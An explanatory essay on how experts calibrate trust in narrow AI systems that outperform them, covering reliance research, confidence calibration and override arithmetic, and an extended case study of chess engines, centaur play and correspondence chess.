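# How experts calibrate trust in narrow AI systems that already outperform them

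## What calibrated trust means when the system is better than the expert

In several professions, skilled people now work with AI systems that do a central part of the job better than they do. Chess and Go players study with programs they cannot beat. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, often start from a shape predicted by a program. Weather forecasters, mathematicians and some doctors are in a similar position. Most of these systems are narrow, meaning they do one kind of task and little else. All of them make mistakes, so their users have to decide when to accept an answer and when to reject it.

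Psychologists and engineers studied that decision in cockpits, control rooms and factories long before the current systems existed. Lee and See's review of that work, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from that attitude. People can rely on automation too much, which researchers call misuse, or too little, which they call disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

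A navigator who doubts an instrument can find the ship's position another way and compare the results. This kind of check is less useful when the system is better at the task than the person checking it.

### Why doing the task again is a poor check

Experts usually check a colleague's answer by working it out themselves. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this "direct calibration", a term he takes from Philip Kitcher. A scientist uses their own opinions about a subject to judge how much authority another scientist deserves. This works well enough between rough equals, but if the checker is clearly worse, a disagreement is mostly evidence that the checker has made a mistake.

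Goldman writes about the novice, who has no opinions in the field worth using but still has to choose between rival experts. An expert facing a stronger system is somewhere between the novice and the peer. They have informed opinions and can often recognise a good answer that they would not have found, but their disagreement alone is weak evidence that the system is wrong.

Track records partly solve this problem, and Goldman thinks they may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people can't tell today whether the prediction is true, but anyone outside in Santa Fe that day will be able to. A forecaster who gets many such predictions right, on questions with too many possible answers for lucky guessing, has demonstrated expertise to people who don't share it. So it can be reasonable to trust a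 source that one cannot match. But a track record is an average, so it doesn't show whether the source is right in the particular case the expert has to decide.

### Trust, confidence and averages

Calibrated trust means relying on a system no more and no less than its reliability on the case at hand justifies. This requires all three properties of trust that Lee and See describe. Calibration, in their narrower sense, is the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is whether trust follows particular functions and moments or only the system as a whole. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of how lay users respond when they learn a model's limitations, states that users have to recognise situations of high and low reliability and adapt to them, which shifting their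 average level of trust does not achieve.

Trust should also match a system's trustworthiness for the right reason. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), automation researchers call trust calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness produces it. Someone who trusts a good system because its interface looks polished would trust a bad one with the same interface.

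A system is superhuman on average when it is better than the best people over ordinary cases. It need not be better on every case, and it may have a failure region, an identifiable class of cases on which it does much worse than on average. Suppose a system is right on 950 of 1,000 cases, and 40 of the 1,000 belong to a class on which it gets only 20 right. Its accuracy is about 97% outside the class and 50% inside it, which is no better than guessing on a yes/no question. An expert couldn't infer this difference from the overall accuracy of 95%, and may have trouble discovering it from experience because such cases may go a long time without coming up.

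Many systems attach a confidence to each answer, which can help if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right. Answers given at 90% confidence, for example, should be right about 90% of the time. Experts can check this by grouping past answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. The table shows these counts for two invented systems, A and B, which are each right on 950 of 1,000 cases.

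| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, system A | Right, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 792 (99%) | 780 (97.5%) |
| 90% | 100 | 90 (90%) | 88 (88%) |
| 70% | 80 | 56 (70%) | 66 (82.5%) |
| 60% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

Only system A's confidence is calibrated. An expert with time to look closely only at the 200 answers below 99% confidence would be reviewing 42 of the 50 errors with A, but only 30 of 50 with B. B's other 20 errors are among the answers with at least 99% confidence.

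However, a system that attached 95% to every answer would be perfectly calibrated over these 1,000 cases but would not help the expert choose which to examine. Calibration over all cases also does not guarantee calibration within each type of case. The eight errors in A's top row could all come from 16 cases of one unusual type, and answers marked 99% would then be right only half the time for that type.

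### When an override helps

An override is an expert's decision to set the system's answer aside and use their own. Take 1,000 cases on which the expert and the system each give an answer:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 780 | 170 |
| System wrong | 20 | 30 |

Suppose the system scores 950, the expert scores 800, and the expert can override the system on cases of their choosing. If the system had *s* of those cases right and the expert has *e* right, the final score is 950 − *s* + *e*. This beats the system's own score if and only if *e* is larger than *s*, meaning that the expert is right more often than the system on the overridden cases. The condition doesn't depend on their overall scores, so an expert who is much worse in general can still improve on the system by choosing well which cases to override.

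Choosing which cases to override is hard. Cases that both get right add one to *e* and one to *s*, so they cancel, and cases that neither gets right add nothing. The difference comes only from the 170 cases that the system alone gets right and the 20 that the expert alone gets right. An expert who always overrides gets 800 right, 150 fewer than the system alone. An expert with perfect judgment about when to step in would override only the 20 and get 970 right.

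An expert in between might override the system in 15 of the 20 cases where only the expert is right, and in 15 of the 170 where only the system is right. That corrects three quarters of the errors the expert could fix, but it also replaces about one in eleven of the answers that only the system got right. The gains and losses cancel, so the final score is 950, the same as the system's alone. To improve on that score, the expert must be more than 8.5 times as likely to override when only they are right as when only the system is right, because the second kind of case is 8.5 times as common.

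The usual measurements can hide this. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, describes measuring appropriate reliance by how often a user accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The expert above accepts 935 of 950 correct answers, or 98%, and catches 15 of 50 wrong ones, or 30%. Both rates describe the behaviour fairly, but neither shows that the overrides were worthless. Showing that requires knowing how many of the system's answers were correct and incorrect, and whether the expert's replacement answers were right.

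Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state the condition formally for yes/no questions. Write *H* for the human's answer, *A* for the AI's, *F* for the final decision and *X* for the truth. Their condition, which they call Human Correction, is

Pr(*A* ≠ *X* | *F* = *H* ≠ *A*) > ½.

A human and an AI together provably outperform each of them working alone if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision sides with the human against it. This result assumes that there are two possible answers, that the AI is the more accurate of the two on average, and that the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree. The pair outperformed both in only three of the seven clinical data sets examined. With more than two possible answers, the human and the AI can disagree and both be wrong,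 so one half is no longer the right threshold, but the comparison of *e* with *s* still holds.

Experts may be selective enough about overriding the system if they have information it lacks. Campagner and colleagues call these "broken leg" cases, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose example was a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. An observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. The danger is that people see such exceptions too often, so experts need to find real ones more often than they invent them. Experts' confidence in themselves also matters, but it is a reason to override the system only if they are right more often when they feel more confident.

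The system may also have a failure region, a class of cases in which the expert does better. If it has none, knowing what kind of case it is will not help. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) models a person who blends their own prediction with an algorithm's, and proves that the combination cannot beat both if one of them is at least as good as the other in every class of cases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a different model and reaches a related result. Once the AI is strong enough, bypassing the human gives better decisions than assisting them, and the range of AI capability in which the pair beats both shrinks as the overlap between human and AI grows.

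Never overriding the system can therefore be the calibrated policy. In the example it yields 950, which is better than many conscientious experts would manage by intervening. But this arithmetic treats all errors as equally harmful. When one kind of mistake is far worse than another, the expert should compare the expected harm of the errors rather than count them, and an override that is probably wrong can be sensible.

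### Checking an answer without producing it

In the cases so far, the expert could only compare the system's answer with a rival one. Sometimes they can test the system's answer directly, which can be far easier than finding it. Wei calls this "asymmetry of verification" in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*.

A factorisation shows how much easier an answer can be to check than to find. In September 2026, Stephen Weis published the two prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude (*RSA-896*, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and the equivalent of about 30 years of computing time on a single graphics processor. A laptop can multiply the two factors together in a fraction of a second, so anyone can check the result without having to trust Claude or Weis.

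A completed sudoku is similar. You can check it by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. But according to IEEE Spectrum, nobody knows a method for solving such puzzles that is guaranteed to succeed without trying a huge number of combinations. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly (*Respect the P v NP Problem*, 2026). Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but the question remains open. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) notes that researchers had long regarded this analogue as a warm-up for P versus NP.

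None of this is a reason to expect checking to be easy in general. The P versus NP question concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check, and many useful answers are hard to check. "This program has no security flaw" is a claim about every input the program could receive, so a single bad input refutes it, but no quick inspection confirms it. The claim that a chess move is the best available is similar, because it covers every alternative and every reply. Other answers are predictions, such as a forecast of rain on Tuesday, which is easy to check on Tuesday but impossible to check before then. Deliberate concealment makes checking harder still, because a reviewer has to search everywhere a deceiver could have hidden something.

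How easy an answer is to check also depends on what comes with it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and claim that the product has exactly two prime factors. A reader given only the product may need years of computation to confirm this, but a reader who is also given the factors can confirm it quickly.

### Five questions

Whether an expert can calibrate their trust depends on the setting as well as the expert's judgment. Five questions show how fields differ.

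1. Can anyone check the output independently? A second opinion is not always an independent one. Goldman shows that agreement from a second source adds no evidence if that source would be just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when it is right. Two programs that learned from the same data may come close to this.

2. Has anyone tested the stated confidence against the truth? The test needs many cases with known answers, and they should resemble the case at hand.

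3. How soon do errors show? A track record grows only as fast as the truth arrives. Some predictions meet their test within hours, and Goldman's eclipse is more than a century away.

4. Do the system and its inputs stay the same? A record describes the version that earned it, on the cases it met at the time. After an update, or a change in the kind of case that comes in, part of the old evidence no longer applies.

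5. Does anyone, or the system itself, gain from misleading the user? Lee and See include a possible motive to lie among the things on which trust depends, alongside performance and an understanding of how the system works. Interests can distort without any lying. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies had sponsored.

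## Chess: what an engine's evaluation means and when grandmasters set it aside

Chess players have lived with stronger machines since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Jonathan Speelman, an English grandmaster who has twice been a second (assistant) to a challenger for the world title, writes in *Hand versus chip* (2025) that players now use engines to prepare for games, check them afterwards, and follow other people's games online. The rules forbid engines during a game, so a grandmaster decides at home how far to trust an engine and then has to play the resulting position without one.

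### From a position to a number

The strongest engine, a free program called Stockfish, evaluates a position in two stages. A neural network scores the arrangement of pieces on the board in less than a millionth of a second. The network doesn't look ahead, so its score can be badly wrong when, for example, one side is about to lose a queen. A search makes up for this by trying out moves and replies, scoring the resulting positions with the network, and carrying those scores back to the position on the board.

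Suppose White can choose between two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. After A, the network scores the two resulting positions +0.8 and −0.3, where positive numbers favour White. After B, it scores them +0.2 and +0.4. The engine assumes Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth −0.3 and B +0.2. It therefore plays B and reports +0.2. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

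The engine then repeats the search one half-move, or ply, deeper, and continues for as long as the user lets it. According to Stockfish's FAQ, an engine that examined every continuation could get only perhaps eight or ten plies deep, because most positions offer 20 to 40 moves. Stockfish gets much deeper by dropping most moves early, searching others only shallowly, and following important ones, such as checks, further than the rest. At depth 50 it examines the equivalent of about 1.5 moves per ply, or roughly 640 million positions in total, which takes little more than a second on the best hardware.

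An engine that reports "depth 50" has discarded more than 90% of the moves, occasionally including the one that mattered, so it hasn't checked everything that could happen in the next 25 moves. According to the FAQ, this is why Stockfish can miss a short forced checkmate that a cruder program would find.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is another free engine. Its network is larger and slower than Stockfish's, and it both scores a position and estimates which moves are worth examining. Leela examines far fewer positions than Stockfish and relies more on the network's evaluation of each.

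### What +1.00 means

Engines used to give evaluations in pawns, so +1.00 meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn. In November 2022 the Stockfish developer Joost VandeVondele changed the scale, as NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) records. Since then, +1.00 has meant that if Stockfish played itself from that position, the side with the advantage would win half the games and draw nearly all the others. Each side has one minute for the whole game plus 0.6 seconds per move.

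Stockfish's developers refit its evaluation scale as the engine changes. They last did so on 1 September 2026, using about two million games, as NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) shows. A position that would have shown +0.78 before the update now shows about +1.00, although Stockfish plays the same way as before. A player comparing a new evaluation with notes from August could easily think the position had improved.

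The fitted curve is simple. If *x* is the displayed evaluation and the board holds a typical amount of material, the probability of winning is about

1 / (1 + e^((1 − *x*)/0.2)).

Replacing *x* with −*x* in the same formula gives the probability of losing, and the remainder is the probability of a draw. The first five columns of the table come from this curve, and the expected score counts a draw as half a point.

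| Evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score, Stockfish against itself | Expected score, Lichess formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0.1% | 54% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | 75% | 59% |
| +1.50 | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% | 96% | 63% |
| +2.00 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | near 100% | 68% |

The last column uses the formula from Lichess, a free chess site, which fitted it to games between strong amateurs. A forum post, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, compares this formula with Stockfish's. The comparison is rough because the size of a "pawn" has changed between versions of Stockfish, but the difference is far too large for that to matter much. An advantage of +1.50 is almost always enough for an engine to win, while a person with the same advantage still has to play well to win.

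Stockfish's percentages are confidence scores that developers have tested on millions of games between engines, but people play differently. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that versions of Stockfish chose the move a human had played only 33% to 41% of the time. Even the best players sometimes fail to win positions that an engine would win. In January 2026 the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, drew with Javokhir Sindarov even though the engine rated his position as winning for 25 moves (Plysight, *Sindarov v Gukesh, by the numbers*, 2026).

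A single number also doesn't show how likely a draw is. Leela used to predict only the expected score, so a player who needed a win couldn't tell from a 50% evaluation whether the position was a certain draw or one that either side might well win. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that all its networks since July 2019 predict wins, draws and losses separately.

### How far ahead the engines are

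TechSpot puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history. On a single rating scale, an 800-point gap would mean Carlsen could expect about one point from 100 games. But *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out that the two ratings are not directly comparable, because engines earn theirs against other engines and people against other people. To measure the gap properly, someone would have to score at least a few wins and draws against Stockfish.

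The gap can also be measured in thinking time. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 would match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds against a player with two hours on the clock. The engine has improved a great deal since. Stockfish 18, from January 2026, gained up to 46 rating points on version 17, and Stockfish 19, from September, gained up to 44 more.

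Stockfish also won the latest Top Chess Engine Championship, which ended in April 2026. According to Chessdom, it beat a newcomer called Reckless 59–41 in the 100-game final and took the title for the twelfth season in a row. Top engines draw almost every game that starts from a balanced position, so testers often choose openings that favour one side. Stockfish lost 23 games in the final, but a grandmaster can infer little about their own chances from a loss that began with such an opening.

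### Exact answers in the endgame

With best play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. For most positions nobody can work out which, so an engine's evaluation is an estimate. But programmers have solved positions with few pieces by working backwards from every possible checkmate, and have stored the results in endgame tablebases. Complete tablebases for up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, have existed since the 2010s.

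*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts engines, which find strong moves in any position but usually can't guarantee them, with tablebases, which play perfectly but only in the positions they cover. The paper used tablebases to identify human blunders in recorded games. Engine developers can test a program in the same way by switching off its access to the tablebases, running it on thousands of solved positions, and counting how often it gets the result wrong.

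This gives chess something few fields have, a large set of hard questions whose answers are known with certainty. But these questions all come from the very end of the game, so a program that scores well on seven-piece endings might still misjudge a crowded position from the opening.

When Stockfish has access to the tables, its display mixes estimates with exact results. It shows 200.00 for a position that the tables list as won, and 199.50 when it has found a forced 25-move route to such a position. These scores encode a result and a distance, not an advantage in pawns.

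### Where evaluations go wrong

A fortress is a position in which one side is far behind in material but has a defence that the other side can't break. The Penrose Institute, a British research organisation, publicised an extreme example in 2017. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's: K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop and P for pawn. It is White's move.

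```
8   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7   p  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6   k  p  P  .  .  .  .  .
5   q  r  p  .  b  .  .  .
4   r  p  P  .  .  b  .  .
3   p  P  .  .  .  .  b  .
2   P  .  .  .  K  .  .  .
1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has only a king and four pawns. Engines of the time gave Black a winning advantage, but the position is a draw. Black's queen, rooks, king and pawns have no legal moves. Only the bishops can move, and all three are on dark squares, which they can never leave. White's king and pawns are all on light squares. As long as White leaves the rooks alone and keeps moving the king from one light square to another, Black can't capture anything or give check.

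A person can prove this in a minute or two by thinking about the colours of the squares. Minimax search has no step corresponding to that argument. In every line it examines, Black still has the extra queen and rooks when the search stops, so the huge score barely changes. The rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 plies away. An evaluation that stays large without growing as the game goes on is a warning sign, because a side that is really winning should eventually make progress.

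Fortresses are a failure region, as defined earlier. Stockfish's percentages can be accurate over millions of games and still be far too high for these positions. However, Stockfish's developers report that version 18 detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", although they don't give a measurement.

Engines can also miss long or well-hidden plans. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela on a composed puzzle in which White is behind on material but can force checkmate. The solution starts with a knight check and includes a sacrifice two moves later. Leela searched 60 million positions without finding it. It spent 92.5% of the search on a capture by the same knight and only 7.4% on the winning check. Its network had rated the check as unpromising, and the search found nothing to correct that rating because the sacrifice looks bad until the whole checkmate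 is visible. Better engines may solve this puzzle, but any search that ignores most moves can have the same difficulty. Some seven-piece endings take more than 500 perfect moves to win, far more than any search can follow without a tablebase.

Selective search also explains why an evaluation can jump after a long stable period. The engine returns to discarded moves as it searches deeper, and may then find that one of them works. An evaluation that has held steady through a long search is therefore better evidence than one that appeared a second ago, but it isn't proof, since an engine can give a fortress the same wrong evaluation for many plies.

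These weaknesses seldom matter to someone checking their own games. *The Engine Is An Oracle*, an essay by a regular player and chess writer, argues that engines are almost never wrong for practical purposes and that their remaining mistakes are getting rarer. This claim rests on the writer's experience rather than a test, but it fits the rating gap. Nobody has found a weakness in Stockfish comparable to the one that lets amateurs beat superhuman Go programs.

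### How players test an evaluation

The simplest test is to let the engine run for longer. Stockfish's FAQ advises users who want the best evaluation to do this, and to have the engine search for only one best move. Many players like to see its top three or four moves, but the engine then has to divide its search between them, and its first choice gets worse.

Players can also test a line by playing it out. When a move seems to make no sense, *The Engine Is An Oracle* recommends making it, trying the obvious replies, and seeing how the evaluation changes. Its author can almost always work out the reason within a few moves. If a reply that the player expected to lose leaves the evaluation unchanged, the player has either misunderstood the position or found something worth a longer search.

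It helps to choose what the engine analyses. Speelman often turns one on for about a second to get the evaluation, then turns it off and tries to understand the number himself. He also directs it towards moves the players are probably considering. Watching Wesley So beat Gukesh in the 2025 Sinquefield Cup, Speelman wondered about a continuation for Black that looked entirely natural. The engine immediately produced a brilliant reply that gave White a significant advantage.

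An engine may not alert a player to a losing move that a human opponent might well play. In *Wetware*, McShane (2022) describes how the 17-year-old grandmaster Andrew Hong prepared for a game in the US Junior Championships. Hong knew which 17th move the engine recommended for Black and had found a good answer to it. In the shower, he wondered about a different, more human move. The engine hadn't flagged that move because it loses by force, but White's winning line is extremely complicated. Hong went back to the computer and learned the line. His opponent thought for more than half an hour and then played the move Hong had wondered about.

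A second engine can also help. Stockfish and Leela search so differently that a disagreement between them is a good reason to spend more time on a position. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Stockfish's developers trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. If Leela's network consistently scores some type of position wrongly, Stockfish's may have learned the same mistake. This is Goldman's problem of a second source that would agree with the first whether or not the first was right. Stockfish's deeper search may correct the mistake, but its evaluations are not independent of Leela's.

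Some of an engine's errors can be detected without knowing the correct evaluation. If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the evaluation, and neither should mirroring the position. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested Leela this way on 400,000 positions from real games and found some equivalent positions that it gave opposing evaluations, so at least one evaluation in each pair had to be wrong. Each search covered only 400 positions, so these errors are probably much rarer in the long searches that grandmasters use.

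### When the best move is the wrong one to play

Grandmasters often set aside an engine's first choice because their opponent is human, though they accept that the move is best against perfect play.

Suppose one move leads to an equal game, with an expected score of 50%. Another gives 40% if the opponent finds the one good reply, but 70% if they miss it. If the opponent finds the reply with probability *p*, the second move is worth 0.4*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*), which is more than 0.5 whenever *p* is below two thirds. Minimax in effect sets *p* to 1. A player who knows the opponent's habits and how much time is left on the clock may have a much better estimate, based on information the engine doesn't have, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

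Opening preparation relies heavily on such estimates. Top players all have excellent software, so the opponent has usually studied the engine's top-rated line too. Speelman writes that players look further down the engine's list for playable moves that others could plausibly have overlooked. According to TechSpot, the chess journalist Peter Doggers told Bloomberg that players have given up on getting a clear advantage from the opening and now go for surprises. In the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu won a game with a move that engines had long rated as inferior. The former title challenger Peter Leko, who was commentating, hadn't seen it for 25 years. But another of Praggnanandhaa's prepared lines failed in the same tournament when Ian Nepomniachtchi worked his way out of it.

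The danger for a player with a prepared line comes when the line runs out. Speelman warns that the engine may be right that a position is good, but that this is little help if the opponent plays an unexpected move and the player can't work out why it is bad. The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical preparation "hitting spacebar", after the key that makes the engine's top move appear on the board. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) describes how contenders spend months on lines they mostly never use, and need to understand why the moves in their files are good as well as remember them.

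Both players in the current title match have teams, and Sindarov's includes Nodirbek Abdusattorov, another leading Uzbek grandmaster, according to ChessBase's *The hour of the seconds* (2026). In the third game Gukesh, playing Black, surprised Sindarov with a bishop move on move five. The Pioneer's *Gukesh out-prepares Sindarov as third game ends in draw* (2026) quotes Sindarov as saying that his side had checked the move, "but not that deep". He thought Gukesh had known everything until about move 15. Gukesh called the position roughly equal, with a slightly ugly structure for Black, and gave his team much of the credit. His preparation gave him a large lead on the clock, but Sindarov held the draw despite having about seven seconds left at one point. Neither player said where engines rank the bishop move, so it may have been an engine's first choice that Sindarov's team had neglected.

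On move 13 of the sixth game, Sindarov, playing Black, gave up a rook for a knight. Shahade (2026), in *The Masterpiece and the Mistake*, notes that the sacrifice was not "winning" and admires it for that ambiguity. Gukesh ran short of time, and Sindarov won in 25 moves despite an inaccuracy of his own, noted in Prokerala's *World Chess Championship* (2026). Shahade credits Sindarov with excellent opening preparation, but he may have found the sacrifice during the game.

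A player may also reject the engine's move to avoid complications. In *Why You Shouldn't Always Trust The Engine*, the Swiss grandmaster Noël Studer describes a position he gave a student. White could start a forced checkmate in seven moves, take a free rook, or exchange queens. Studer recommends the exchange because White will then win 99.9% of the time. The checkmate is the engine's choice, but a human might get it wrong. Taking the rook lets Black force a draw with endless checks. When he is losing, Studer prefers complications. He would rather be at −10 with queens on the board and some counterplay than at −3 in a quiet endgame he is sure to lose.

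Simplifying is safe only if the player has judged the simpler position correctly. Gukesh lost the fifth game after he overlooked part of a line and offered a queen exchange that led to a bad endgame. Here the correct move was also the practical one, and an engine would have shown him the problem at once.

The state of a match can also change the calculation. Gukesh was two points behind by the ninth game, so draws were not much use to him, and he chose the Modern Defence in the hope of winning chances with Black. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) calls the game the most error-ridden and most enthralling of the match. Sindarov missed several chances to win, and the game was drawn after 41 moves. As of 5 December 2026, Gukesh is still two points behind with five games left.

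## Chess: whether a human still adds anything to an engine

A few kinds of chess let players consult an engine during the game. These games come close to directly testing whether a person who can overrule the engine at every move does better than the engine alone.

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed pairing human players with chess engines. In León, Spain, in 1998, he played a match of what he called "Advanced Chess", in which each player had a PC running an engine of their choice. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, writes that he wanted to combine the best of human and machine and produce the highest level of chess ever played. The match ended 3–3, and Kasparov thought the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

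### The amateurs who won in 2005

In 2005 an online chess site held the PAL/CSS "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers, including human-engine teams, which are often called centaurs. Several groups of strong grandmasters entered with several computers each. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament. Kasparov credits their skill at "coaching" the machines to look deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

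The process includes choosing which positions to analyse and when to stop. These choices already mattered in ordinary preparation. *How computers changed the world of chess* (Kelemen, 2025) describes a game from the 2004 title match in which Vladimir Kramnik and Peter Leko had both prepared the same line with engines. Kramnik's team stopped their computer too early and thought his position was fine. Leko, who had Black, won the game because his team had let their computer run longer and seen that Black was winning.

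A single tournament is weak evidence for a general rule, but *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) counts eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 and reports that centaurs consistently came first. The human partners therefore very probably added something.

However, humans had more to add to the engines of 2005. According to Kelemen, that was the last year a human beat an engine under normal conditions, when Ruslan Ponomariov defeated the program Fritz. Grandmasters had been beating engines by aiming for long-term strategic advantages that the programs tended to overlook, and a centaur could use the same knowledge. Engines also searched more slowly, so coaching them to look deeper helped more. Stockfish now searches so fast that it needs much less help. Kasparov's claim was reasonable for 2005, but it doesn't follow that a good process still beats a strong engine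 alone.

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated what happens to a human-engine team as the engine's advantage over the human grows. Maia, a program trained to predict human moves, stood in for a strong amateur, and Leela served as the engine. Neither used search. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed. Their opponent was a version of Stockfish.

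With partners of similar strength, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone 35%. With a stronger version of Stockfish as manager, the team scored between 48% and 50%. Making this manager much stronger barely helped, although at its strongest it would have scored 94% by playing its own moves. This is probably because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when the weaker partners had to. A network that learned from game results alone which partner to rely on in which positions scored 54%.

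The researchers then paired the same Maia with increasingly strong versions of Leela. Both managers still beat Leela alone after the first increase in its strength, but neither did after that. An "oracle" manager, which could simulate how the game would continue after each choice, improved on Leela even in the most unequal teams. It rarely chose Maia's move, so the useful overrides were few, and the other managers couldn't find them. The oracle also knew exactly how the opponent would reply, which no human partner does, so its score probably overstates what a real centaur could gain.

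### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines and tablebases. Before engines were strong, the best players won many games. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses. Aleksandr Dronov needed only three wins and 13 draws to win the final that ended in 2018 (ICCF, *World Championship 29 Final*). Since then, wins have almost disappeared.

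| Final | Games finished | Draws | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd, 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 17, of which one player lost 13 |
| 33rd, 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 10, all because a player died |
| 34th, began December 2024 | 54% by August 2026 | all | none |

*32nd iccf wc statistics*, a post on Chess.com, gives the figures for the 32nd final. Without the 16 games of the player who lost 13, only four of the remaining 120 had a winner. A contributor to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of that player's losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even, so the player may have stopped playing. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that all ten wins in the next final followed Dronov's sudden death. Ten players share that title. The following year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*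 (Tani, 2026) is the source for the unbroken run of draws in the current final.

Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins was due to a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) gives three examples of what he thinks he contributed to his games.

In Edwards's game against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas, engines favoured castling on move 21 because White would come out a pawn ahead. Edwards overrode them because he saw that castling would let Black set up a blockade, a kind of fortress, and draw. He played a rook move instead, reached a different endgame and won.

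In his 2017 win against Evgeny Lobanov, by contrast, Edwards found a new bishop move that seems to lose a piece when an engine searches only a short way ahead. Its purpose becomes clear a few moves later, when White can sacrifice a bishop. Edwards calls the move "human inspired and computer confirmed". He chose what the engine should analyze but accepted its evaluation. Proposing a move for the engine to check is much safer than overriding the engine, because a bad idea wastes only some computer time.

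The third example is a 119-move game against Sergey Osipov in the world final. Edwards wanted to force Black to advance a particular pawn. The first step took him 38 moves, in a sequence that he says "no computer would consider or find" (*32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*). The next step would have taken so long that Black could have claimed a draw under the 50-move rule, so Edwards tried another plan, but the game was still drawn. He now thinks long manoeuvres like this, in positions with fixed pawns, may be the main hope left for humans.

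### Do the draws show that humans add nothing?

Many people who follow computer chess think the human is now a formality. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum thread from November 2023, one contributor joked that the final was 17 versions of Stockfish playing each other. Another, Uri Blass, said he wouldn't be surprised if the only win came from a player copying the engine's move wrongly. The result two years later was close to what Blass described. A reader commenting on Nickel (2025), *Not all draws are the same*, argued that engine championships already do what correspondence chess does, without the people.

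I𝗍 is possible to accept the results and still doubt this conclusion.

Chess is probably a draw with best play, and engines now defend well enough to hold almost any balanced position. If so, players will draw nearly every game whether they add a little to the engine or nothing, and their results won't show the difference. *ICCF tries to value draws*, another forum thread, mentions an ICCF trial that uses the unbalanced openings from engine championships.

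Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who says around 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn, is testing a different remedy. In November 2025 he started a 13-player event in which a win scores 5–0 and a draw scores 3–1 for the side that finishes with more material, or 2–2 if material is equal. If the same players kept getting the better draws, they would be doing something the others weren't, but that might only be using faster computers. And, as another reader objected, more material doesn't always mean better winning chances.

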